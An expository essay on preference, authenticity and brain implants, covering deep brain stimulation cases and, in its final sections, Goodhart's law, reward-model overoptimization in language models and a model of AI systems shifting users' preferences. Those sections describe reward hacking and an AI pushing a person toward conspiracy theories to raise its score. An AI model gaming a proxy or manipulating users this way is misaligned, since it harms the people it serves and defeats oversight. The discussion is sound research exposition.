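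Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" that always knows what it wants but is hindered by ordinary psychology. They think there is no good evidence that such an agent exists.

The first difficulty is deciding which choices are mistakes. In a well-known experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students choosing and $7.12 for those selling. At least one of these figures seems to be wrong, but the data don't show which.

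A psychological theory might help. Kőszegi and Rabin, in a passage that Pesendorfer quotes, suggest that sellers feel a real loss but forget how quickly the feeling will pass. If so, $7.12 is too high. But this conclusion depends both on how long feelings of loss last, which researchers can measure, and on how much a short-lived feeling should count, which is a judgement they can't settle by measurement.

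Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. They imagine Joe, who picks cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also flawless reasoning, all available information and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. So his choices may depend on the display just as Joe's do.

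If a truly rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent preferences to fill the gaps. The cafeteria couldn't learn what Joe wants from an invented preference for fruit. Similarly, even a Ruth who knew everything about her arm might find comfort and recovery hard to rank, and she too would have to invent a preference.

Infante and colleagues doubt that neuroscientists could find the inner agent in the brain circuits responsible for slow, deliberate thinking. Such thinking evolved after fast, automatic processes, which could guide behaviour without help, and it seems largely to support them. So there is no reason to expect the deliberate system to contain a complete set of preferences of its own.

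### A doctor's version of the problem

Purification also has a medical use. Infante and colleagues describe an example from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments with different risks, but some of the answers conflict.

Let u be the value the patient places on recovering, compared with not recovering. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, raising the chance of recovery by one percentage point is always worth 0.01 × u. Most people don't choose this way. They care more about going from 99% to certainty than from 10% to 11%. Prospect theory, which describes actual choices better, allows for this by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The same improvement is then worth

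[w(p + 0.01) − w(p)] × u,

which is especially large close to certainty. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose estimating the patient's weights from the survey, then replacing w(p) with p. The doctor would act on the corrected preferences.

Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error. The survey stated the probabilities, and someone who has just read that a risk is 1% doesn't believe it is 5%. The patient may instead care about being certain. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial whether people have true underlying preferences, but defend their method as the best available when a decision has to be made from rough data.

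Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which is broadly about reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is about having attitudes that fit together. On the structural view, economists can ask which preferences would be coherent without making the strange psychological claim that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the patient. But conflicting answers can often be made coherent in more than one way. For the unconscious patient, that could mean dropping her special concern for certainty, or keeping it and changing some other answer.

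### What is left to respect

If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no fact about what a patient truly wants in some situations. Some of her preferences can still have value. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one energy company for exactly what another sells for less. A patient who refuses an exercise because she wrongly thinks it will tear a muscle is making a similar mistake, and a therapist can correct it by telling her it won't.

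Some preferences also stay the same however and whenever someone asks. Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on choices that don't change with irrelevant circumstances and accepting that the rest are ambiguous. Ruth may want to use her arm again whether someone asks her in the morning, in the afternoon or on Sunday, and the cafeteria example gives no reason to doubt that wish. But her preference between ten and twelve repetitions might depend entirely on when the therapist asks.

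Where the answer does vary, Infante and colleagues offer economists two options. The first is to tidy up the data openly, which they call regularisation. A doctor who needs a consistent model to choose a treatment can build one, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The second is Sugden's opportunity criterion, which treats people's opportunities to choose for themselves as valuable, whether or not their choices are consistent. People who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

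The second option suits patients who can choose, but it has trouble with people who want fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer give an example, which Schipper quotes, of someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by noon. That person may pick a vegetarian restaurant. Ruth could do the same by asking her therapist not to make the exercise optional. Her request is also a choice, and it conflicts with the one she would make in the afternoon. Measuring her preferences can't settle which choice her exoskeleton should follow, so its designer has to decide or let her decide.

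### Why more brain data doesn't settle it

The same issue has come up in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some researchers have suggested that brain recordings could help a machine learn a person's values, because half an hour of recording contains far more data than half an hour of typing. But the machine would still need a way to separate what a person values from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

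Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) show why this is hard in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person's values by a reward function R and her way of making decisions by a planner p, which turns values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Now define an opposite planner, −p, that does with any values what p would do with the reverse of those values. Then

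(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues her values fairly well behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who pursues them fairly badly. Ruth's skipped sessions fit both the theory that she values recovery but gives in when tired and the theory that she values comfort and gets it efficiently. Preferring the simpler theory doesn't reliably help, because one of the simplest theories is that whatever she does is exactly what she wants.

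Brain recordings would rule out some of these theories. If Ruth's decision to skip always followed activity linked to fatigue, for example, it would be hard to argue that she had calmly weighed the benefits. But the recordings wouldn't show whether a circuit represented one of her values or an obstacle to it. Even a complete wiring diagram of her brain wouldn't settle whether fatigue was interfering with what she wants or giving her a good reason to want a rest.

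People can add assumptions, such as that values change more slowly than beliefs, or that what someone says after a good night's sleep counts for more than what she does when exhausted. With enough such assumptions, extra brain data might become very informative, though how many a machine would need is an open question. Neuroscientists have already partly separated wanting from liking in the brain. Somebody still has to supply an assumption about whether a patient's wanting, her liking or what she says when rested should guide her life.

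## Whose wishes count when the device changes what the patient wants?

A brain stimulator can change the wishes its user relies on to judge it. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a Dutch patient who had to choose between two institutions because of such a change.

A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had received electrodes three years earlier in his subthalamic nucleus, a small, deep brain structure that helps control movement. The electrical current let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself, got into serious debt and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When doctors adjusted the current, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that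 let him move without making him manic.

The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide about his treatment only in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

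This followed his competent decision, but it also left him unable to competently change his mind. His doctors could at least have turned the current down from time to time and asked him again.

His capacity determined which answer to follow, because he had capacity in only one state. To have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, for instance, patients must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. But a stimulator may leave all these abilities intact and still change what the patient wants. The doctors then have two answers, both given with capacity. Many philosophers would choose the authentic one, meaning the one that fits the patient's own values.

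Philosophers disagree even about the Dutch case. According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Felicitas Kraemer treats it mainly as a question of authenticity, while Walter Glannon treats it mainly as one of autonomy, or governing one's own life. Richter objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

Anorexia nervosa is a difficult test for any theory of authenticity because the illness may shape the values a patient uses to judge the treatment. Researchers have been exploring deep brain stimulation as a treatment. A hypothetical patient, Nora, has had anorexia for 15 years and asks for a stimulator because she wants to be rid of the illness. She cares much less about being thin while the device is on, but when it is off she says that thinness is part of who she is and that the device takes it away from her.

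### A self to discover

Perhaps Nora has a true self that she needs to discover, whether or not she recognises it. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) cites psychological research showing that most people believe in a true self of this kind and assume that it is deep, fixed and mostly good, especially morally. Nora's family would probably tell her that the real Nora is the one who eats. But the research describes how people judge one another's true selves, and doesn't show that anyone has one. If people do have hidden selves, some of them might be unpleasant.

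Jacinta Tan and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the family, but for a different reason. They argue that an extreme desire for low weight is a "pathological value", which can't be authentic because it belongs to the illness. On this view, Nora's doctors could disregard what she says when the current is off.

This guidance is clear, but it lets clinicians decide which of a patient's values are really hers, and many patients disagree with them. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope identify five views among people with mental disorders. Some think their healthy self is the authentic one, and some think any trait produced by medication is inauthentic. Some regard the illness as part of who they are, and others feel they have two equally authentic selves. A fifth group thinks authenticity is irrelevant and only wants to know which treatment leads to a better life. If the illness can never be part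 of the self, patients who regard it as part of themselves are wrong, and it is hard to see what evidence could show them that.

### A self to choose

Other philosophers doubt that there is a hidden self to find. They think that people make themselves by choosing, and that a trait is authentic if the person endorses it on reflection. David DeGrazia's version has several conditions. The person must prefer a way of life, identify with that preference, and be honest about it. The identification also mustn't result mainly from influences that the person would find alienating on careful reflection. (Frankfurt's second-order desires belong to the same family of views.)

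Nora could meet these conditions both with the current on and with it off. After equally careful reflection in each state, she might endorse eating and regard her illness as the alienating influence when the current is on, but endorse thinness and regard the current that way when it is off.

Erler and Hope object that this view doesn't help someone who is trying to work out which desires are her own. If Nora is told that whatever she wholeheartedly commits herself to will be authentic, she learns nothing, because she was asking in order to decide what to commit herself to. Pugh and colleagues add that reflection is a guide to authenticity only if the reflection is itself authentic. Nora reflects with values that may have come from her illness or from the stimulation.

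The objection is less serious when nobody disputes the values a patient uses to decide. For example, a patient can decide whether a steadier hand is worth slightly slurred speech without first proving that the wish to speak clearly is her own.

### A self at one moment

Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill treat authenticity as synchronic, which means people can judge it at a single time without looking at the patient's history. Their example is someone who has had severe OCD for years. More obsessions and compulsions would fit her life story so far, but her real self might be better off without them. This view is attractive in Nora's case because, on this view, her illness is no more authentic for having lasted 15 years.

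Nyholm and O'Neill also think that a person's true self depends on what that person values. But Nora's present values depend on whether the device is on. Pugh and colleagues point out that if history is irrelevant, her present values can only be checked against each other.

For patients whose values are unstable in this way, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest looking at which values other people regard as sensible or legitimate, including people who don't share them. If the patient's values fall well outside that range in one state and inside it in the other, this is some reason to think the second state better expresses her true self. By this test, Nora's doctors would probably leave the device on.

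Pugh and colleagues reply that other people's values are strange evidence of what is most individual about Nora, and they suspect that relying on them would allow a disguised form of paternalism. Nyholm and O'Neill propose relying on them only when the patient's own values can't settle the matter, so the proposal wouldn't count against a contented eccentric. But Nyholm and O'Neill still need to explain why conventional values are more likely to be Nora's own, rather than better for her.

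### Values that fit together over time

Pugh and colleagues' own theory combines discovery with choice. They think that valuing something means believing there is good reason to pursue it. A person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. When two desires conflict, the person decides which matters more in light of everything else she values, and the preferred desire can then become part of her true self.

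They build on the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who gives three reasons to identify the self with such a set. Its parts tend to last because reasons support them, and the person can defend them when challenged and feels comfortable calling them her own.

Even a large change is authentic if the person can make sense of it in terms of values she already had. Pugh and colleagues give the example of Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which persuades him because he already minds dying that way, although he hasn't connected it with his miserliness. A person can revise any of her values like this as long as she has others that make sense of the change, just as sailors repairing a raft at sea can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on.

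This is also their answer to Erler and Hope. Nora can check her reflections against her other values and against how she came to hold them. No single value has to be confirmed in advance, just as some philosophers think beliefs can support one another without a foundation of certain beliefs.

This approach improves on telling Nora to decide wholeheartedly, because it gives her and her doctors something to investigate. They can ask why she wants to be thin, whether her reasons have any basis in fact, and whether thinness conflicts with other things she has long cared about, such as travelling or having children. Her request for the operation also matters, because if she agreed to stimulation in order to stop wanting thinness, she can understand the change as something she was aiming for, even if she doesn't know how the current produced it.

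But values can fit together because an illness has shaped all of them. After 15 years, Nora may have arranged her work, friendships and self-respect around eating very little, and a new wish for dinner with friends may not fit well with the rest. Pugh and colleagues accept that anorexic values can be authentic in long-term patients. They also have no easy answer for someone with two coherent sets of values, since she would have to use one set to choose between them. Other people can only remind her of what is at stake.

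### Unwanted urges and altered values

Pugh and colleagues distinguish between stimulation's effects on a patient's traits and its effects on the patient's values, which can help doctors decide whether to leave a stimulator on. One of their cases is a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual under stimulation and insisted that his partner satisfy him. Afterwards he would return to his "normal self" and realise that he hadn't been able to control urges he didn't want. His values were intact, so he could decide for himself whether relief from Parkinson's was worth this side effect.

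Apathy, another recorded effect of stimulating the same brain region, is more worrying. Suppose an apathetic patient asks to continue treatment because she no longer cares about the things she has stopped doing. Her request is poor evidence that she should continue, especially if she says something different when the stimulation is off. A wellbeing score might not reveal the problem either, because someone who has lost interest in her garden may not be sad about it.

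### Asking with the current on and off

Pugh and colleagues had suggested in earlier work that patients reflect on their moods and behaviour both on and off stimulation. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, turn this into a procedure for treatment decisions:

1. If a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, change the device's state and test again. The right state can be either one. The Dutch patient was competent only with the current off, while someone whose stimulator prevents epileptic seizures may be competent only with it on.
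2. If the patient has capacity, record the decision, offer to switch the device, wait for the effects to fade or build up, and ask again.
3. If the answers match, act on them. If they differ, find out how to proceed.

They illustrate the second step with an imaginary woman who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the tumour. A longer and riskier one might remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of the longer operation unacceptable, but when it is off, she feels able to cope with them. She understands the options equally well either way.

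Deep brain stimulation suits this check because most of its effects wear off within hours, whereas some drugs take weeks to leave the body. But switching the device off doesn't restore the patient to how she was before the operation, because scars and slow changes in brain tissue remain. Other treatments also change what people want. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue in *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders* that stimulation raises the same ethical issues as drugs and psychotherapy. Meier and D'Sa would extend their check to short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate.

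The check is a small burden compared with a mistaken cancer operation, and doctors could start using it now. It works less well for the devices discussed here. Switching off a depression device for an afternoon may reveal little, since Alagapan and colleagues' patients recovered over months, and a longer break could bring on a relapse. An adaptive stimulator also has no single "on" state to compare with "off". A researcher quoted in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) wonders how patients can consent to stimulation that keeps adjusting itself, when it is "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

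Matching answers aren't conclusive either. If Nora refuses a feeding tube in both states, the stimulator probably isn't responsible, but the illness might be.

### When the two answers conflict

Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to handle conflicting answers:

| Strategy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer given in the device's usual state | It reflects the conditions in which the patient normally lives | Those conditions may change, for example if doctors later reduce the current |
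| Follow the latest answer | The patient has had the most time and information | The patient may have spent very little time at that setting |
| Follow the earliest answer | The patient usually gives it in the device's usual state | The patient has had the least time to think, and the law lets competent patients revise earlier decisions |
| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state | The patient can respond to both sets of reasons | It is slow, and the patient always responds from one state or the other |
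| Redesign the treatment options until the answers agree | Nobody has to overrule either answer | It is often impossible, and may leave the patient little real choice |

They decline to name a winner, because doing so would mean taking sides in the debate about authenticity.

Following the patient's latest answer is closest to current practice, but it has the awkward consequence that the order of appointments can decide the treatment. The woman with cancer gets the smaller operation if a surgeon sees her with her stimulator off in the morning and on in the afternoon, and the larger one if the order is reversed.

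Showing Nora her own reasons would probably work better. With the current on, she could read that she had felt able to manage the recovery, and might recognise her present pessimism as an effect of the device. But Meier and D'Sa warn that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning. Nora might dismiss anything she had said with the current on as an effect of the device, and anything she had said with it off as an effect of her illness. Switching the device again wouldn't help, because she has no neutral state from which to compare them.

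A doctor or relative could judge which answer better fits the patient's life story. But doctors seldom know their patients well enough, and a competent patient would have to agree to a relative's involvement.

### What users say about their own changes

Philosophers have written a great deal about these problems, but there is little quantitative data on them. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviews 77 publications. Of these, 65 are commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, ten are interview studies, and only two contain quantitative data.

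Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, searched more widely and found 36 studies based on what users had told researchers. Autonomy was central to 20 of them, in four different ways. Many users felt that a device gave them more control over their lives. Some had become more dependent on technology and medical support. Some thought that doctors had told them too little before they consented. The fourth issue was who would be responsible if a device malfunctioned. Several users were happy to leave control of the settings to professionals, so patients don't always want to escape dependence on a doctor.

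Users also described new preferences. One went from the Rolling Stones and the Beatles to Johnny Cash after getting a stimulator. Another developed a shopping compulsion and later called it "ridiculous". Only the shopper is known to have disowned the new preference, so Pugh and colleagues would find the shopping easier to classify than the music.

Of the 36 papers, 23 reported improved symptoms and 16 reported negative effects on users' experience of themselves. These are counts of papers, so they don't show how many patients experienced either.

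A wellbeing score can miss changes that patients consider important. Christine Kenneally's New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) describes a French study of people two years after they received a brain implant. In 65% of cases a marriage or relationship had broken down, and 64% of patients wanted to leave their careers. One man said he felt like RoboCop. Yet the patients' depression was no worse than before, and their anxiety was the same or better.

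The figures don't show that stimulation caused the break-ups, since severe illness also strains marriages and recovery can make leaving possible. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness. *I Miss Being Me* reports his interviews with 17 people treated for Parkinson's disease, which point in a similar direction. Patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery also felt more estranged from themselves afterwards.

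### One implant, two reactions

A device can change someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 people who had received an experimental epilepsy implant. The implant recorded activity from the surface of the brain, and a handheld unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely. Four of the six felt more in control of their lives. One said of the device that "it became me" and that "with this device I found myself".

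She was evidently Rita Leggett, whom Kenneally later interviewed. Leggett had lived with epilepsy since birth and received the implant at 49. Its warnings gave her time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. In 2013 the company behind the trial ran out of money, and she had to have the device removed. She felt she had left part of herself behind. More than six years later, she wept when Kenneally asked about it and said she missed it.

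Researchers who studied the case argue that Leggett had become a new person and that the company failed to preserve that person. According to the Miami Herald, they also say the company dismissed her objections to the removal. In Kenneally's gentler account, the trial team was sympathetic and let her keep the implant as long as possible. With the company gone, nobody could have repaired a broken lead.

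Leggett suffered a loss whether or not the implant had made her a new person. She could plan an ordinary day for the first time in about thirty years, and then she lost that ability. Her change also easily passes Pugh and colleagues' test, because the implant gave her information she had always wanted and she decided what to do with it.

Hannah Galvin, another participant, hated the same device. She had coped with epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible. The warning light then flashed constantly, correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the implant out. The warnings were accurate, but they made her see herself in a way she had never accepted.

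Interviews like these are the only way to learn what such an experience is like, but they can't confirm everything a patient says about herself. When the patient who had "found herself" added that nothing could stop her, Gilbert and colleagues thought she might be overestimating what she could do. They also note that people may become estranged from themselves without realising it.

### What researchers worry about

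The people who build adaptive stimulators share some of these concerns. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom were working on adaptive stimulation trials. Patients' autonomy and control over the stimulation came up in 57% of the interviews, and effects on personality and identity in 30%. Privacy and data security came up in 91%.

One researcher expected patients to mind automatic control more when it affects mood than when it treats a tremor, because a patient can think of a tremor as a malfunction, while mood, anxiety and energy are closer to the "core sense of being". Another feared that a device might misclassify a patient's happiness at a family wedding as the start of mania and bring the depression back during the party.

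The researchers were imagining how patients might feel, and the percentages show what they brought up, not how often it happens. One of their colleagues saw little to worry about, because patients trusted the team and knew how the device was set. Muñoz and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which most people with conventional stimulators preferred clinicians to control the settings.

### The missing interviews about depression

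Research on users has concentrated on Parkinson's disease. Of Starke and colleagues' 36 studies, 19 concerned Parkinson's and only four involved deep brain stimulation for depression. One of those four had six participants, and another had 15, some of whom had OCD rather than depression. Changes of mood or personality are usually side effects in Parkinson's treatment, whereas treatment for depression is meant to change how the patient feels.

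Patients' reports have still influenced the debate. *Staying in the Loop* draws on accounts from people with early stimulators for depression and OCD, and warns that automatic adjustment may leave patients out of decisions about their own states of mind. It proposes a relational view, in which a person's agency depends partly on other people and can come to depend on a device. This view fits Leggett's case well, but it is less clear how a patient could work with a stimulator whose adjustments she never notices.

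More recent interviews mostly deal with other matters. *Acceptability of home-based transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) in bipolar depression* (2025) reports on how acceptable people found treatment at home with a weak current through the scalp. In earlier interviews about ordinary depression, people mainly talked about effectiveness, side effects, the time the treatment took, and feeling looked after. Such interviews help to predict whether patients will keep using a device, but not whether they will recognise their later wishes as their own.

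*The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) describes a quadriplegic patient who controls movement through an implant, which felt more natural the more the patient used it. Sometimes the decoder triggered a movement without a command, and the patient would wonder, "Did I think that?" A person can at least see an arm move unexpectedly, but if a mood decoder made the same kind of mistake, a depressed patient might have only an unexpected wish to go out or stay in bed, which people without implants also have.

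Clinicians who treat many patients tend to find the philosophers' cases unrepresentative. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes changes in personality and identity as "not the norm" and typically mild, temporary and manageable. This may well be right, but the interview studies are too small to confirm or refute it. If a stimulator gave one in four depressed patients wishes that they would later disown, even a random sample of six patients would include none of them about 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18).

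People who volunteer for trials of brain implants have usually tried everything else and have agreed to brain surgery, so they may be unusually hopeful or unusually ready to leave their old selves behind. Those who do badly may also be missing from the data. Gilbert told Kenneally that patients with poor results sometimes stop replying, and knows of several who killed themselves after receiving an implant. All of Starke and colleagues' studies took place in Western countries, and none followed users for more than a year. Without a comparison group of similar patients who have no implant, researchers can't separate the effects of stimulation from those of recovery, a change of medication or the illness itself.

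To find out how often stimulation changes what depressed people want, researchers would have to ask the same patients about their values before surgery and for several years afterwards, at different device settings. They would also have to keep in touch with those who leave the trial.

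## How could a machine raise the score without helping the patient?

When brain stimulators made users manic or fond of Johnny Cash, those changes were side effects. A learning machine that maximises a wellbeing score is more worrying, because changing its user can raise the score. A patient who has stopped hoping for much, for example, may be easier to satisfy and so score higher. The machine could also leave the patient's wishes alone and raise the score in ways that don't benefit the patient. Researchers have studied this second problem for longer, and its simplest case needs only a little mathematics.

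### Benefit plus error

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about a version of the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual modern wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Imagine an exoskeleton that can choose from a large number of settings. Let B be how much a setting benefits the patient, and let e be everything else that affects the score, from decoder mistakes to comfort that does the patient no good. The score is then

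W = B + e.

Measure all three from their averages, so that an average setting has a score of zero. In the simplest case B and e are independent, both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and they vary by the same amount. For a setting with score w, the expected benefit and the expected error have to add up to w:

E[B | W = w] + E[e | W = w] = w.

Because B and e have the same distribution, swapping them would change nothing, so the two terms must be equal:

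E[B | W = w] = w / 2.

A setting that scores 10 points above average therefore brings 5 points of benefit on average, and the other 5 are error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a more general version, in which the benefit is on average a fraction Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(e)) of the score. If the error has four times the variance of the benefit, only a fifth of the score is benefit.

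In this simple case the score exaggerates the benefit, but maximising it still helps the patient. Repeated testing wouldn't remove the error e, because it is systematic. Measured in standard deviations of the benefit, the best-scoring of 100 settings would score about 3.5 on average and provide a benefit of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 would score about 5.4 and provide 2.7. A designer who took the score at face value would overestimate the benefit by more after the wider search, but the patient would still do better.

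### When only the error grows

The picture changes if the machine can find actions that raise the error and not the benefit. Suppose the score measures how free of frustration the patient is, and the exoskeleton can do any share of the lifting. With no help the patient can't complete the movement, and with too much help the arm does no work. These invented numbers show the pattern:

| Share of the lift done by the exoskeleton | Score | Strength gained |
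|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 6 |
| 40% | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

If clinicians test the score on settings between 0 and 40%, they will find that it rises with strength and conclude that it is a good proxy. But a machine that learns to raise the score will move beyond that range towards 100%, where the score is highest and the patient gains nothing.

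Clinical records could make the same mistake look sensible. Patients who are recovering well are probably less frustrated, because a stronger arm makes the exercises easier. The records would then show that calm patients do better, even though calming a patient doesn't strengthen the arm.

An exoskeleton might raise the score without making the patient more comfortable. If the decoder has learned to classify muscle activity from straining as frustration, a limp arm will add less of that activity to the recording and raise the score, even if the patient is bored or annoyed.

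Choosing the score carefully can't guarantee that raising it will help the patient. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be "unhackable". Unless ranking every possible way of acting by score gives the same order as ranking them by benefit to the patient, some change in the machine's behaviour will raise the score and lower the benefit. The proof doesn't show that a given machine will find such a change, or that the change will do much damage.

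The risk also depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose one setting in a thousand makes an electrode slip and adds 100 points to the score. A machine that tries ten settings will probably find none of these, but one that tries 10,000 will find about ten and choose one of them, although they are no better for the patient than a setting picked at random. Statisticians call a distribution with this many extreme values heavy-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as the errors become more heavy-tailed relative to the true goal, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other, and also give an example of heavy-tailed errors causing this kind of harm.

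### Measurements from language models

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. Engineers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when engineers optimise a language model too hard against these predictions. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

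The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. In one version the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best. The gold score then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the machine's behaviour has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. The researchers fitted the curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

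The simple case shows that independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to proxies that fail on unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The exoskeleton that takes over the whole lift goes wrong in the same way.

Larger proxies and more training data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. If a wellbeing decoder needed 2,000 comparisons, a patient who made 20 a day would take 100 days to supply them.

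Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. In their model the improvement can never exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the designers allow, σ is how much the true quality of the answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the machine more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The researchers checked the predicted dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and it fitted the results very closely (R² of 97 to 99%).

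Because of the logarithm, extra feedback has surprisingly little effect. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. No patient could supply a million comparisons, and pooling data from many patients would be hard because decoders transfer poorly between people.

Both studies used a reward model in place of people, so the exact curves may not apply to a brain signal. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the judgements people give and what they want. In rehabilitation that mismatch could easily be the larger problem.

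*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most reported failures of this kind are harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective. But it also proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. A system that controlled a patient's stimulation, exercises and conversations for a year would have many more ways to raise a flawed score than an exoskeleton with five settings, which can do only limited damage.

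### A patient who is easier to please

Better decoders and more feedback would narrow the gap between score and benefit. They wouldn't stop a machine from raising an accurate score by changing the person it measures. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this possibility with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

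- s, the state of the world, such as how strong the patient's arm is
- θ, the patient's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the patient evaluates what happens
- a, the machine's action
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that this action leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of this step as judged by someone in cognitive state θ

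Standard models of learning machines have only one reward function, but in this model a person's evaluation of the same event can change. Ruth, the stroke patient, might hate a May session in which the exoskeleton does all the work, then look back on it fondly in July because she no longer cares about recovering. The designers have to decide whether the Ruth of May or the Ruth of July should judge that session, because the model doesn't determine which evaluation to use.

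### Why influence pays from the third step

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob values a step in which the system does nothing at +10 and a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories at −100. The first such step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system stops influencing him, he returns to his natural state.

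Let Bob judge each step as he is at the time. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, and doing nothing earns 10H. Influence earns more when 90H > 200, so it pays from the third step onwards:

| Steps | Influence every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 2,800 | 300 |

With the same numbers, an exoskeleton could take over Ruth's exercises and persuade her to be content with that. She would be upset in the first session and happy in the next 29. A stimulator might avoid even the initial penalty, because the patient might not notice the change as it happened. If the first step were worth 0 instead of −100, influencing the patient would raise the total score from the second step.

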